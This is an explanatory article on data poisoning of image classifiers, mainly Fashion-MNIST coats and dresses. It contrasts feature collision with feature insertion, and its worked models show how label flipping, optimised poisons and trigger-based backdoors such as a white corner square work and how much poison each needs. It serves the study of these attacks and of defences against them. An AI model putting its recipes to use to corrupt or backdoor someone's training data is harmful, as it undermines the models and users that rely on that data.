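# Feature collision and feature insertion in data poisoning

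## Data poisoning and its two mechanisms

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples, and somebody else trains a model on the result. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned models for images, speech and medical records. Poisoning is a practical worry because people who train large models can rarely vouch for all of their data. An outsider needs little access, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020). They can leave a corrupted file on the web for a bot to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter.

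*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes two mechanisms of data poisoning. In feature collision, the poisons (examples the attacker has made or altered) share features with clean data but have different labels. In feature insertion, the poisons carry a new feature, which the model learns to link to a label the attacker has chosen.

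### How a classifier learns

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as coats and dresses. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) presents a dataset of 70,000 product photographs from the online shop Zalando, in ten classes that include coats and dresses, each shrunk to a greyscale grid of 28 × 28 pixels. Each image is therefore a list of 784 brightness values with a label attached. Zalando's in-house fashion experts assigned the labels, and a separate team reviewed them. Hong and colleagues used a subset of coats and dresses, with 5,400 of each for training and another 2,000 images for testing.

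The model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given an image, it returns a probability $p$ that the image belongs to the class "coat". A loss function turns that probability and the image's label into a penalty. For this kind of task, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ if the label is "coat" and $-\ln(1-p)$ if the label is "dress". Suppose the model returns 0.9 for a photograph of a coat. The loss is about 0.11 if the photograph is labeled "coat" and about 2.30 if it is labeled "dress". The formula treats the label as correct regardless of what the photograph shows, and a poisoner can exploit this.

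Training is a search for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $m$ examples small. It proceeds in steps:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla J(\theta_{\text{old}}), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \dots + \ell_m(\theta)}{m}$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on the $i$-th image and its label when the weights are $\theta$, and $J$ is the average of these losses. The gradient $\nabla J$ points in the direction that raises the average loss fastest, so each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, with the learning rate $\eta$ scaling the size of the step. In practice the trainer takes many steps, each using the gradient on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set. Because the loss is averaged over individual examples, each example contributes its own term to the gradient, and a poison's term has the same weight as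 any other.

Here, a feature is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the input's label, whether or not people notice it. For images of coats, features might include long sleeves, a line down the front, or a faint regularity in the shading that people would not think to mention.

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in a late layer, usually the last before the output, are the image's position in feature space. Two images are close together in feature space if the network gives them nearly the same numbers, even if they look very different to a person. In a network that distinguishes coats from dresses, the output layer divides this space with a flat boundary and labels an image according to which side it is on.

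### What a poisoner can change

In the threat model of Hong and colleagues, the attacker prepares poisons offline and blends them into the training data. The attacker chooses what the poisons contain, how many to add, and whether to add them before the model's first training or later, when its owner updates the trained model. The attacker cannot directly change the weights or the training procedure. An attacker who can rewrite the weights or the code is stronger, and NIST lists those capabilities separately as model control and source code control.

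Hong and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the model's weights, at least in part, but cannot modify the model directly. They deliberately assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that works against one should also work against an attacker who knows less. The assumption is also somewhat realistic, since many people build on the same few public networks.

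When poisons are added affects how much of the network they can change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, distinguishes between fine-tuning and training from scratch, where all the weights start at random values and change. In the survey's version of fine-tuning, the user downloads a pretrained network, keeps the layers that map images into feature space fixed, and trains only the classifier on top. Poisons added during fine-tuning can shift the boundary between coats and dresses, but they don't move any images in feature space.

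The number of poisons is the poisoning budget. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) formally defines the budget $k$ as the maximum number of changes an attacker can make to the training set by adding, removing or replacing examples. Experimental papers more often state the budget as a share of the data. Cinà and colleagues count up to 10% as a small amount of poison and up to 30% as medium. Ten percent seems high for "small", since in the two-class set of 10,800 images it would be 1,080 pictures, a lot to add unnoticed to a catalogue that people look at.

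Attackers differ most in how much control they have over the labels. An attacker who controls them can leave the images unchanged and relabel coats as dresses, an attack called label flipping. Often, though, someone else assigns the labels. If an attacker got a few photographs into Zalando's catalogue, the company's fashion experts would still label a coat as a coat. That attacker needs clean-label poisons, whose labels look correct to a person, and must alter the image itself, usually too faintly for anyone to see.

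### What a poisoner may want

The literature sorts attacks by their goal:

- An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, lowers accuracy on most test inputs. The model confuses coats and dresses throughout the catalogue, until it is no longer worth using.
- A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen test inputs, which the attacker does not alter. One particular coat comes out as a dress, and the model handles the rest as before.
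- A backdoor attack changes the prediction on any input that contains a trigger, which is a pattern such as a small patch. The attacker has to put the trigger into the poisons and later into the test image as well.

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data. The measure of success also depends on the attacker's goal. For indiscriminate attacks, the natural measure is the drop in test accuracy. For targeted and backdoor attacks, it is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's chosen label. In these two cases, the attacker normally wants overall accuracy to stay the same to avoid suspicion.

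### Feature collision

Hong and colleagues define feature collision as mixing poisoned examples into the training data so that the model "learns the opposite of what it would from clean data". A simple example is a picture of a coat labeled "dress". The picture has the same features as clean pictures of coats, but its label trains the model to associate those features with dresses.

A little arithmetic shows what comes of the contradiction. Suppose the same coat photograph appears $k$ times in the training set with the label "coat" and $j$ times with the label "dress". The model has to return one probability $p$ for all of these copies, so their total loss is

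$$-k\ln p - j\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = k/(k+j)$. With one copy of each, the best the model can do is 0.5, a coin toss. With nine honest copies and one poison it settles on 0.9 and still answers "coat". So "the opposite" is a bit strong as a definition. A collision first makes the model less sure, and it reverses the answer only where the poisons outweigh the clean examples.

Real training images are similar but not identical, so the model can to some extent memorise an odd example without changing its predictions on the others. The balance between poisoned and clean examples can also differ between groups of similar images. A few poisons won't outweigh 5,400 clean coats, but they may outweigh the handful of clean coats that closely resemble one particular test image. According to Hong and colleagues, indiscriminate attackers cause collisions in the features that help to classify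 most test inputs, while targeted attackers cause them locally, to change the answer on a small subset.

### Feature insertion

In feature insertion, the attacker gets the model to learn something that it would not have learned from clean data. Roughly as Hong and colleagues describe it, the attacker looks for a property that the targets share but that is not important for classifying them, builds poisons with this property, and gives them the label that the attacker wants the targets to receive. The model still correctly classifies inputs without the property.

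Their example of feature insertion is a small white square in the top-left corner of images all labelled "coat". Fashion-MNIST suits this example because Xiao and colleagues inverted the brightness of the photographs and centred each garment. The background is therefore nearly black and the corner is usually empty, so a white square there is a feature that clean images lack.

The poisoner could copy 108 images of coats and dresses from the two-class set (1% of it), paint the square on each and label them all "coat". No clean image contains the square, so it appears only in images labelled "coat", and the formula above gives $p = 1$. Once the model has learned the link, it classifies a dress with a white square as a coat, but still classifies a dress without one as a dress. This attack differs from the collision with the coat photograph mainly in needing fewer poisoned images, because there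 are no clean examples of the inserted feature to outnumber.

The two mechanisms can be hard to separate. A dress with a white square and the label "coat" is still a dress in nearly all of its pixels, so it conflicts with the clean dresses much as a mislabelled dress without the square would. The model can fit both the poisoned and the clean dresses only after it has learned to detect the square. Whether a poison works by collision or by insertion therefore depends on which features the model ends up relying on, and you can't always tell this from the poison alone.

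Hong and colleagues divide poisoning into two goals, indiscriminate and targeted, with no separate category for backdoors. They discuss the white square under targeted poisoning, though they acknowledge that it is a backdoor technique. If backdoors are treated as a separate goal, the example may not be good evidence about targeted attacks, because in those the attacker cannot add anything to the test image.

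### Two meanings of "feature collision"

Before Hong and colleagues used the term "feature collision" for a mechanism, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) had used it in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* for a particular way of crafting poisons. The attacker picks a target image, which is the test image that the model is to get wrong (a coat, say), and a base image, which is a clean picture from the other class (a dress). The attacker then changes the pixels of the dress very slightly until its activations match those of the coat. A person still sees a dress and labels it "dress", but in feature space the image is a coat with the label "dress". Calling this method "feature-space matching" is less ambiguous and leaves "feature collision" free for the mechanism.

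Most of the literature still uses the narrow meaning. Goldblum and colleagues define feature collision attacks as a kind of targeted poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues list feature collision among the strategies for altering training images. NIST and a more recent survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), use the phrase for the procedure of Shafahi and colleagues. Somebody who looks the term up will thus probably learn that feature collision is a targeted attack, while a reader of Hong and colleagues will learn that indiscriminate attacks rely on it. These statements seem to contradict each other, but each is correct under its own definition of the term.

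Confusing feature-space matching with feature collision does more harm when people apply findings about the method to the mechanism. Matching is one of several ways to produce a collision. Label flipping is another, and it requires no optimisation and no knowledge of anybody's network. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* notes that the attack of Shafahi and colleagues needs access to the victim's model. This requirement limits the method but not the mechanism, because a poisoner who can label a photograph of a coat "dress" doesn't need to know the model's internals. Matching may also cause feature insertion, since Hong and colleagues themselves list the attack under both mechanisms.

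In their introduction, Hong and colleagues write that indiscriminate attacks rely on feature collision and targeted attacks "mainly" on feature insertion. Under their definitions, however, targeted attacks can also cause local collisions, and an indiscriminate attack could use feature insertion. This leaves open whether the attacker's goal determines the mechanism or only makes one of the two more convenient.

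## Telling the mechanisms apart by their gradients

A poison acts on a model only through the gradient it contributes during training, so if collision and insertion are different mechanisms, their gradients should differ. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences, hoping to build a defence on them, and compared the gradients of poisons and clean examples using two measures. The magnitude ratio is the length of the poison gradient divided by the length of the clean one. The cosine similarity is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a small enough model, both measures are easy to calculate by hand.

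### A classifier with two features

Take a logistic regression that tells coats (label 1) from dresses (label 0) using two numbers. The feature $x_1$ sums up the garment and is +1 for a coat and −1 for a dress. The feature $x_2$ is 1 if the picture has a white square in the corner and 0 if it does not. The model adds up $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into the probability of "coat". With cross-entropy loss, an example $x$ with label $y$ has the gradient

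$$(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y)\,x$$

which is the model's error multiplied by the input. Suppose that training on clean data has brought the weights to (2, 0). The model then gives a coat a probability of $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and ignores the square, which it has never met.

| Training example | Label | Gradient | Length relative to clean | Cosine with clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat (1, 0) | coat | (−0.119, 0) | 1 | 1 |
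| Coat (1, 0) | dress | (0.881, 0) | 7.4 | −1 |
| Coat with square (1, 1) | dress | (0.881, 0.881) | 10.4 | −0.71 |
| Square alone (0, 1) | dress | (0, 0.5) | 4.2 | 0 |

The mislabelled coat is a pure collision. Its gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to the clean coat's and is 7.4 times as long. That factor is $e^{w_1}$, so it depends on how much the model has already learned. In an untrained model with $w_1 = 0$, the two gradients are equally long, while at $w_1 = 4$ the ratio is 55.

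The coat with a square pushes both weights down, since each training step goes against the gradient. Clean coats and dresses push $w_1$ back up. They have no effect on $w_2$, because $x_2 = 0$ for all of them and the second entry of their gradient is therefore zero. So $w_2$ keeps falling. Once it reaches −4, the patched coat has a score of −2 and a probability of 0.119, which fits its label "dress". A coat without the square still gets 0.881. (In the white-square example of Hong and colleagues, the square goes with "coat" instead. The sums come out the same with the classes swapped.)

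### What each mechanism costs

Suppose an attacker flips the labels of a share $p$ of each class and uses no squares. As with the repeated coat photograph, the loss is smallest when the model's probability for the correct class equals the share of honest labels, so $\sigma(w_1) = 1-p$. Solving for the weight gives

$$w_1 = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $p = 0.1$ the weight is 2.2, at 0.3 it is 0.85 and at 0.45 it is 0.2. The model becomes less confident as $p$ rises, but it classifies every garment correctly until $p$ passes 0.5, where the weight turns negative and all the predictions reverse. With 5,400 images in each class, the attacker has to relabel 2,701 of each. Longer training does not help the attacker, because the clean examples are still there at every step.

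This threshold holds for flipped labels. An attacker who also designs the images can do more harm with each poison. In a model with $D$ weights, honest examples have gradients in nearly unrelated directions, so each has little effect on the model, whereas the attacker can align the gradients of all the poisons. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) roughly estimates that this could make a crafted poison about $\sqrt{D}$ times as harmful as a flipped label, or 28 times for a linear model with one weight for each of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image. The estimate assumes that honest gradients spread evenly over all directions, so it probably overstates the attacker's advantage for photographs as alike as these.

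Insertion has no such threshold, but it takes longer with fewer poisons. Let a share $q$ of the training data be coats with the square, labelled "dress", and hold $w_1$ at 2. Each step lowers $w_2$ by $\eta q\,\sigma(2 + w_2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The model classifies patched coats as dresses once $w_2$ falls below −2, which takes about $2.9/(\eta q)$ steps. With a learning rate of 1, that is roughly 290 steps if 1% of the data is poison and 2,900 if 0.1% is.

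Trainers often add a penalty on large weights, which sets a minimum for $q$. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2$, the pull towards zero at $w_2 = -2$ is $2\lambda$ and the push from the poisons is $q/2$, so the attack works only if $q > 4\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.0001$, this requires at least five poisons in 10,800 images.

A single poison can be enough to create a backdoor. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) train a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the model gets right by a wide enough margin. They add one poison that lies entirely in a direction where clean data are always zero, such as a pixel that is always black. The poison creates a backdoor if its length exceeds $1/\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the weight of the data relative to the penalty. On clean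 inputs, the best poisoned classifier then gives exactly the same outputs as the best clean one. This is because the classifier splits into two perpendicular parts, one for the clean data and one for the poison, and the poison's part has no effect on clean inputs.

The last row of the table shows this poison, a white square with no garment. Its gradient has no entry for $w_1$, so there is no collision. A human labeller would find such a picture odd, but Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection aside.

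The model must also have enough capacity to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of additional irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorise on top of the correct classifier. Under its formal conditions, a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero and cannot succeed if it is zero. In the two-feature model, removing $w_2$ means that a coat with a square can't be distinguished from any other coat. Its label "dress" is then an ordinary flipped label, and the attacker again needs more than half the data.

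### A dial between collision and insertion

The brightness of the square determines how much of each mechanism a poison uses. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attacker who takes examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to each and flips its label. At $\alpha = 0$, the attack is plain label flipping. As $\alpha$ grows, the model can fit more of the flipped labels using the trigger alone. In the paper's linear models with unlimited data, the weights then converge on those that the clean examples alone would have produced. When data are limited, accuracy on clean inputs also rises as the trigger gets stronger. This happens because a limited sample leaves random noise in the weights, and the weight on the real features grows relative to that noise as the poisons interfere less. The gain disappears with unlimited data because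 there is no such noise.

One might expect the attack to improve with $\alpha$ as well, but it does so only up to a point. For the squared loss, the model's weight on the trigger is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $B$ and $C$ are positive constants (this $C$ has nothing to do with the one above). The expression peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then declines. A glaring trigger needs only a small weight to fit its label, and a small weight achieves little if the trigger in the test image is fainter. Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. They trained it on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with 5% poisons and a 2×2-pixel trigger in the corner.

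How well a trigger works also depends on where it is placed. According to Flynn and colleagues, it works best along directions in which clean data vary least. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) concludes that the best trigger lies where the density of clean data falls fastest, and that an arbitrarily small trigger can work if clean data don't vary at all in some direction. The black corner of a Fashion-MNIST image is close to this ideal, so an experiment that puts a white square there shows insertion under nearly the most favourable conditions possible.

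### The Fashion-MNIST experiments

To produce collisions, Hong and colleagues overlaid images of dresses with randomly chosen coats and kept the label "dress". An interpolation ratio between 0.1 and 1 set how much of the coat was blended in. They added 100 of these poisons to 10,800 clean images of coats and dresses and trained a linear model from scratch for 40 epochs (passes through the data). They also trained a small neural network, already trained on all ten classes, for another 20 epochs with the same 100 poisons. After each epoch, they compared the average poison gradient with the average clean one.

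Both runs match the result for the mislabelled coat in the table. The poison gradients were longer than the clean ones throughout, and the cosine was negative. Including more of the coat in the picture made both patterns more consistent, and in the retrained network it brought the cosine closer to −1. The ratio of poison to clean gradient length was also higher in the retrained network than in the model trained from scratch. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the clean gradients, which are small once a model has learned the clean data, and the factor $e^{w_1}$ supports this explanation.

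There is a problem with reading much into these signs, though. At the exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. With $n_c$ clean examples and $n_p$ poisons,

$$n_c\,\bar g_c + n_p\,\bar g_p = 0$$

where $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$ are the average gradients. Unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, and the magnitude ratio is $n_c/n_p$. This is true of any poison in any model that cannot fit all its data.

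In a later experiment in the same paper, Hong and colleagues trained the linear model on 4,320 poisons alongside the 10,800 clean images, for which the formula predicts a ratio of 2.5. They measured an average of 2.53 for random label flips and 2.50 for a far stronger attack, which reduced the model's accuracy about six times as much. The ratio here seems to depend on the number of poisons and hardly at all on their effect. Consistent with this, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that poisons had much larger gradients than clean examples, but that the poisons' gradients were smaller when there were more of them.

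For insertion, Hong and colleagues used the white square with the label "coat", in sizes from a single pixel to 14×14, a quarter of the picture. They added about 600 patched images, equal to 1% of the full training set, and retrained the same network for 20 epochs. In the early epochs, the gradients resembled those under collision. The differences then shrank, and by the end both the magnitude ratio and the cosine were close to zero. Hong and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the square with minimal disturbance to what it had already learned.

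The two-feature model reproduces the shrinking gradient but not the fading cosine. At $w_2 = -4$ the patched coat's gradient is down to 1.4 times the length of the clean one, and at −6 to 0.2 times. A ratio near zero means that the model fits the poisons better than it fits the clean images. The gradient for the input (1, 1) is always a multiple of (1, 1), so its cosine with the clean gradient stays at −0.71 however well the model fits the poison. Mixing in patched dresses, as Hong and colleagues did by drawing from any class, doesn't make the cosine fade either. With equal numbers of coats and dresses, it starts at −0.61 and drifts to −0.69.

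For the cosine to reach zero, poisons and clean images have to stop acting on the same weights. The toy model has only $w_1$ for the garment, and a patched coat always acts on it. A network with hidden layers can use some units only for the square, and clean images then don't act on those units. It is also possible that both gradients are small and partly noise late in training, since two unrelated directions in the space of the first layer's roughly 200,000 weights are almost certain to be nearly at right angles. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

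Later work supports the first one, at least for backdoors. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, scored 14 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In their summary of the study, Peinemann and colleagues describe right angles between the gradients of the backdoor and of the ordinary task as a key characteristic of these attacks.

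The fading also occurs in networks trained from scratch, a case Hong and colleagues did not test for insertion. In *COLLIDER*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) plotted the gradients of CIFAR-10 images, some with small triggers. The poison gradients were scattered in an untrained network, and after three epochs they still tended to be longer than the clean ones. The differences gradually disappeared after the first few epochs, so Dolatabadi and colleagues had to add another signal to their defence.

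Whether the poison gradient dies out is therefore a better test of the mechanism than its initial size. The test can still mislead, because a large network can eventually memorise a hundred mislabelled coats, and their gradients would then vanish too. The two retraining runs are also only roughly comparable, because they used different numbers of poisons and different learning rates (0.04 for collision, 0.01 for insertion).

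### The table of earlier attacks

Hong and colleagues then apply the two mechanisms to ten earlier papers. Their table has a row for each attack, and the rows fall into two groups:

| Goal | Models attacked | Mechanism | Magnitude difference | Orientation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate (six attacks) | Support vector machines and other linear models | Collision | High | High |
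| Targeted (three attacks) | Deep neural networks | Collision and insertion | High | Unstable or high |

The remaining paper, the oldest of the ten, appears under both goals with the mechanism left blank.

Hong and colleagues assumed the table's pairing of goals with mechanisms, so the table is not strong support for it. They reason that an indiscriminate attacker wants to disturb the clean gradients as much as possible and must therefore use collision. They then infer what the gradients should look like from the mechanism, by analogy with their own experiments. The last two columns are therefore expectations, and the paper describes them that way. Apart from random label flipping, Hong and colleagues measured gradients for only two of the attacks. One is the strong indiscriminate attack with the ratio of 2.50. The other is the feature-space matching of Shafahi and colleagues with a single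 poison, where the ratio averaged 7.46 over 50 epochs in one example of a successful attack.

Another weakness of the expectations for targeted attacks is that they come from the white-square experiment, which used a backdoor. The expectation "unstable or high" is also so broad that hardly any measurement could contradict it.

The paper also does not give a single account of targeted attacks. In the introduction, Hong and colleagues write that these attacks rely "mainly" on insertion, but their table lists both mechanisms without ranking them. When they later explain their results for the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, they write that "the attacker exploits feature collision locally" and do not mention insertion.

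In nearly every row of the table, the goal of the attack also correlates with the kind of model attacked. Indiscriminate attacks were mostly against linear models trained from scratch, and targeted attacks were mostly against deep networks. Only one of the indiscriminate papers tried neural networks, and according to Hong and colleagues, its attack lowered their accuracy by less than 1%. A linear model has little capacity to learn extra rules compared with a deep network, so the pattern in the table may reflect the models people were attacking before 2020 as much as the attackers' goals.

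The strong indiscriminate attack, by Steinhardt and colleagues, is labelled "collision" but shows signs of both mechanisms. The linear model gave over 90% of the attack's poisons the attacker's label throughout training, compared with less than 30% for random label flips. The 4,320 poisons were just three different images, one of them repeated 3,970 times, and they looked nothing like real coats and dresses. The model learned them readily, as one would expect of insertion, but its accuracy on clean images also fell, as it would under collision.

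## Indiscriminate attacks by feature collision

To cause errors on most test inputs, an attacker has to change how the model uses features that most test inputs have. Inserting a new feature usually doesn't help. In the two-feature classifier, clean test images have no white square, so the weight on the square doesn't affect them. Unless the attacker can perturb the whole training set, the poisons have to contradict what the model learns about the garment itself from the clean examples.

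Most papers on these attacks state the budget relative to the number of clean examples, so 100% means one poison for every clean example.

### Random label flipping

Flipping labels at random is the simplest attack, but it is weak because correct labels outnumber the flipped ones. Hong and colleagues added 4,320 images with flipped labels to 10,800 clean images of coats and dresses. This was a budget of 40% relative to the clean set, but the flipped images made up only 29% of the mixture. The relative accuracy drop, the accuracy lost divided by the clean accuracy, was 0.028. At that rate, a model that was 95% accurate would fall to about 92%.

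Recent results with ten classes are similar. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels on 8,000 Fashion-MNIST training images with random wrong ones. Logistic regression, which was 83% accurate on clean data, lost 1.9, 3.2 and 5.0 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, lost less than one point at every rate.

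With 20% of the labels flipped and the errors spread over nine wrong classes, each wrong label is on only about 2% of the images in a class, too few to outnumber the correct label. The linear models probably lost accuracy because they fitted some of the random errors, since they had 784 weights per class and only about 800 images per class to train them.

### The two-level problem

A stronger attacker designs the poisons. The problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses the poisons first and the victim then trains on them:

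$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat\theta;\, D_{\text{val}}) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\, L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisons and $D_{\text{val}}$ a set of examples that the attacker uses in place of the unknown test inputs. The problem is difficult because the poisons affect the quantity to be maximised only through the trained weights $\hat\theta$, so the attacker has to work out how the weights would change if a poison changed slightly.

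Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved this for one kind of model. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes, and only the training examples on or inside the margin, the support vectors, determine where the boundary goes. As long as the set of support vectors stays the same, moving one of them slightly shifts the boundary smoothly, and a system of linear equations gives the shift. The attack uses this as follows:

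1. Copy an image from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the model with this poison included.
3. Calculate which change to the poison's pixels would raise the validation loss fastest, and take a small step in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.

The attack therefore starts from an ordinary flipped label, so any change in the error after the first step is due to optimisation. Biggio and colleagues tried it on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST (7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0), with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poisons became blends of the two classes. The 7 labelled "1" developed a straighter lower half, and the 4 labelled "0" developed a ring of noise around it.

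These runs make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. In a later experiment with many poisons, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) found that the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error, compared with about 1% (one image in 101) in the earlier runs.

### Why extreme poisons do more damage

Biggio and colleagues also ran the attack on two clouds of points in a plane. With a linear boundary, the loss kept rising as the poison moved outwards, so they had to confine the poison to a box, and it ended up in a corner.

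The classifier of coats and dresses shows why distance matters. Keep only the garment feature $x_1$, which is +1 for a coat and −1 for a dress, and add poisons with $x_1 = r$ and the label "dress". These are coats exaggerated $r$ times. At $w_1 = 0$ the model's error on every example is one half, so each clean example pushes the weight up by 1/2 and each poison pushes it down by $r/2$. With $\varepsilon$ poisons per clean example, the weight ends up negative, and every prediction reverses, if

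$$\varepsilon r > 1$$

At $r = 1$, this is the majority vote again, so the attacker needs more poisons than clean examples. At $r = 10$, the attacker needs only more than 10% as many poisons as clean examples.

A pixel can't be brighter than white, but this limits $r$ only loosely. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A real coat has bright pixels where the weights are positive and where they are negative, so their contributions partly cancel. An image that is white only where the weights are positive won't look like a coat, but it gets a higher score than any real coat while every pixel stays within the normal range.

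### Thousands of copies of one image

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) replaced the two-level problem with an easier one, in which the attacker maximises the total loss on the training set, poisons included, instead of the loss on test inputs. Losses are never negative, so this total is at least as large as the loss on the clean examples, which approximates the test loss if the model does not overfit. The attacker maximises the same quantity that the victim minimises, so the problem becomes a zero-sum game.

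Their victim first discards outliers and then trains on the rest. For given weights $\theta$, the worst that the attacker can do is

$$U(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta;\, x, y)$$

where $L_c$ is the average loss on clean data, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $F$ is the set of examples that pass the filter. The maximum falls on a single example. If one permitted example has a higher loss than all others, the attacker does best by spending the whole budget on copies of it.

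The algorithm alternates between the two players. It finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current weights, adds it to the poisons, takes a training step on the clean data and this example, and repeats until the budget runs out. The lowest value of $U$ reached is an upper bound on the training loss that any attack could cause against this filter.

Most of the poisons gathered around a single point at the edge of $F$, which explains why nearly all the poisons in Hong and colleagues' coat and dress experiment were copies of one image. At a budget of 40%, they caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.178 or 0.19 (Hong and colleagues give both numbers), compared with 0.028 for random flips. A drop that size would take a model from 95% accuracy to about 78%. Hong and colleagues say the model first sets its boundary to separate the poisons and only then adjusts it to the clean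 images. They call the attack strong but unrealistic, which seems fair, since anyone who checked the training set for duplicates would find it.

With this shortcut, an attack could score well without harming clean inputs, simply because the model fails to learn the poisons. The total loss is a good guide to the damage only if the model fits the poisons. Steinhardt and colleagues found that it nearly always did, except at small budgets.

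They tested the attack on two image tasks, MNIST digits (1 against 7) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), with a filter that was given the true average of each class. Flipping labels did less damage than their attack, and a gradient method like that of Biggio and colleagues seemed to get stuck in local optima. But even the strongest attack never raised the test error above 4%, with budgets up to 30%. On IMDB film reviews, a budget of 3% raised the error from 12% to 23% against the same kind of filter.

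### Separation and the size of poisons

Why are some datasets so much easier to poison? Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear models with a budget of 3% and no filter. The attacks mostly performed alike on any one dataset, but the datasets differed enormously. These are some of their results for support vector machines:

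| Dataset | Test error without poison (%) | Increase from 3% poison (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam e-mails) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the clean model's scores before it turns them into labels. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation within a class. The poison range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a permitted poison can have.

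Attacks work best when the classes are close together, the data within each class are widely spread, and the poisoning points can be extreme. A model's error on clean data is a poor predictor of how vulnerable the dataset is to poisoning. The model for Adult is wrong about a fifth of the time on clean data, but poisoning barely increases its error. Removing the borderline e-mails from Enron lowered the clean error to 0.2% but left the dataset just as easy to poison.

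The condition $\varepsilon r > 1$ roughly fits this pattern. In that model the classes are 2 apart and the poisons range over $2r$, so the ratio of separation to range is $1/r$. The predictions reverse when the budget exceeds this ratio. Enron, at 0.01, is the only dataset in the table whose ratio is below the 3% budget, and it is by far the worst affected. The model is too crude to predict the size of the damage, since reversed predictions would mean an error of nearly 100%, and the error on Enron rose to about 35%.

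Suya and colleagues also prove that, for two bell-shaped classes on a line, the best attack needs only two kinds of poison, one at each end of the permitted range, each labeled as the class at the other end. This is the most extreme form of feature collision. The poisons either shift the boundary or, if they are strong enough, swap its two sides, which makes the error one minus the clean error.

The other result is an upper limit for linear models in general. With the hinge loss it is

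$$\text{test error} \le L_c + \varepsilon\,(1 + S)$$

where $L_c$ is the clean model's average loss and $S$ is the poison range. It holds because retraining can't leave the total loss higher than it would be if the victim kept the clean weights. With a budget of 3% and $S = 3$, poison adds at most 0.12 to the limit. Once $S$ exceeds about 32, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

The table shows only a correlation, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. A second experiment by Steinhardt and colleagues is better evidence that the permitted size matters in itself. They used the same MNIST digits and 30% budget, but their filter calculated the class averages from the poisoned data. The poisons shifted those averages, so the attacker could place poisons far outside the original region. The test error reached 40%, compared with at most 4% when the filter used the true averages.

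### The budget for given weights

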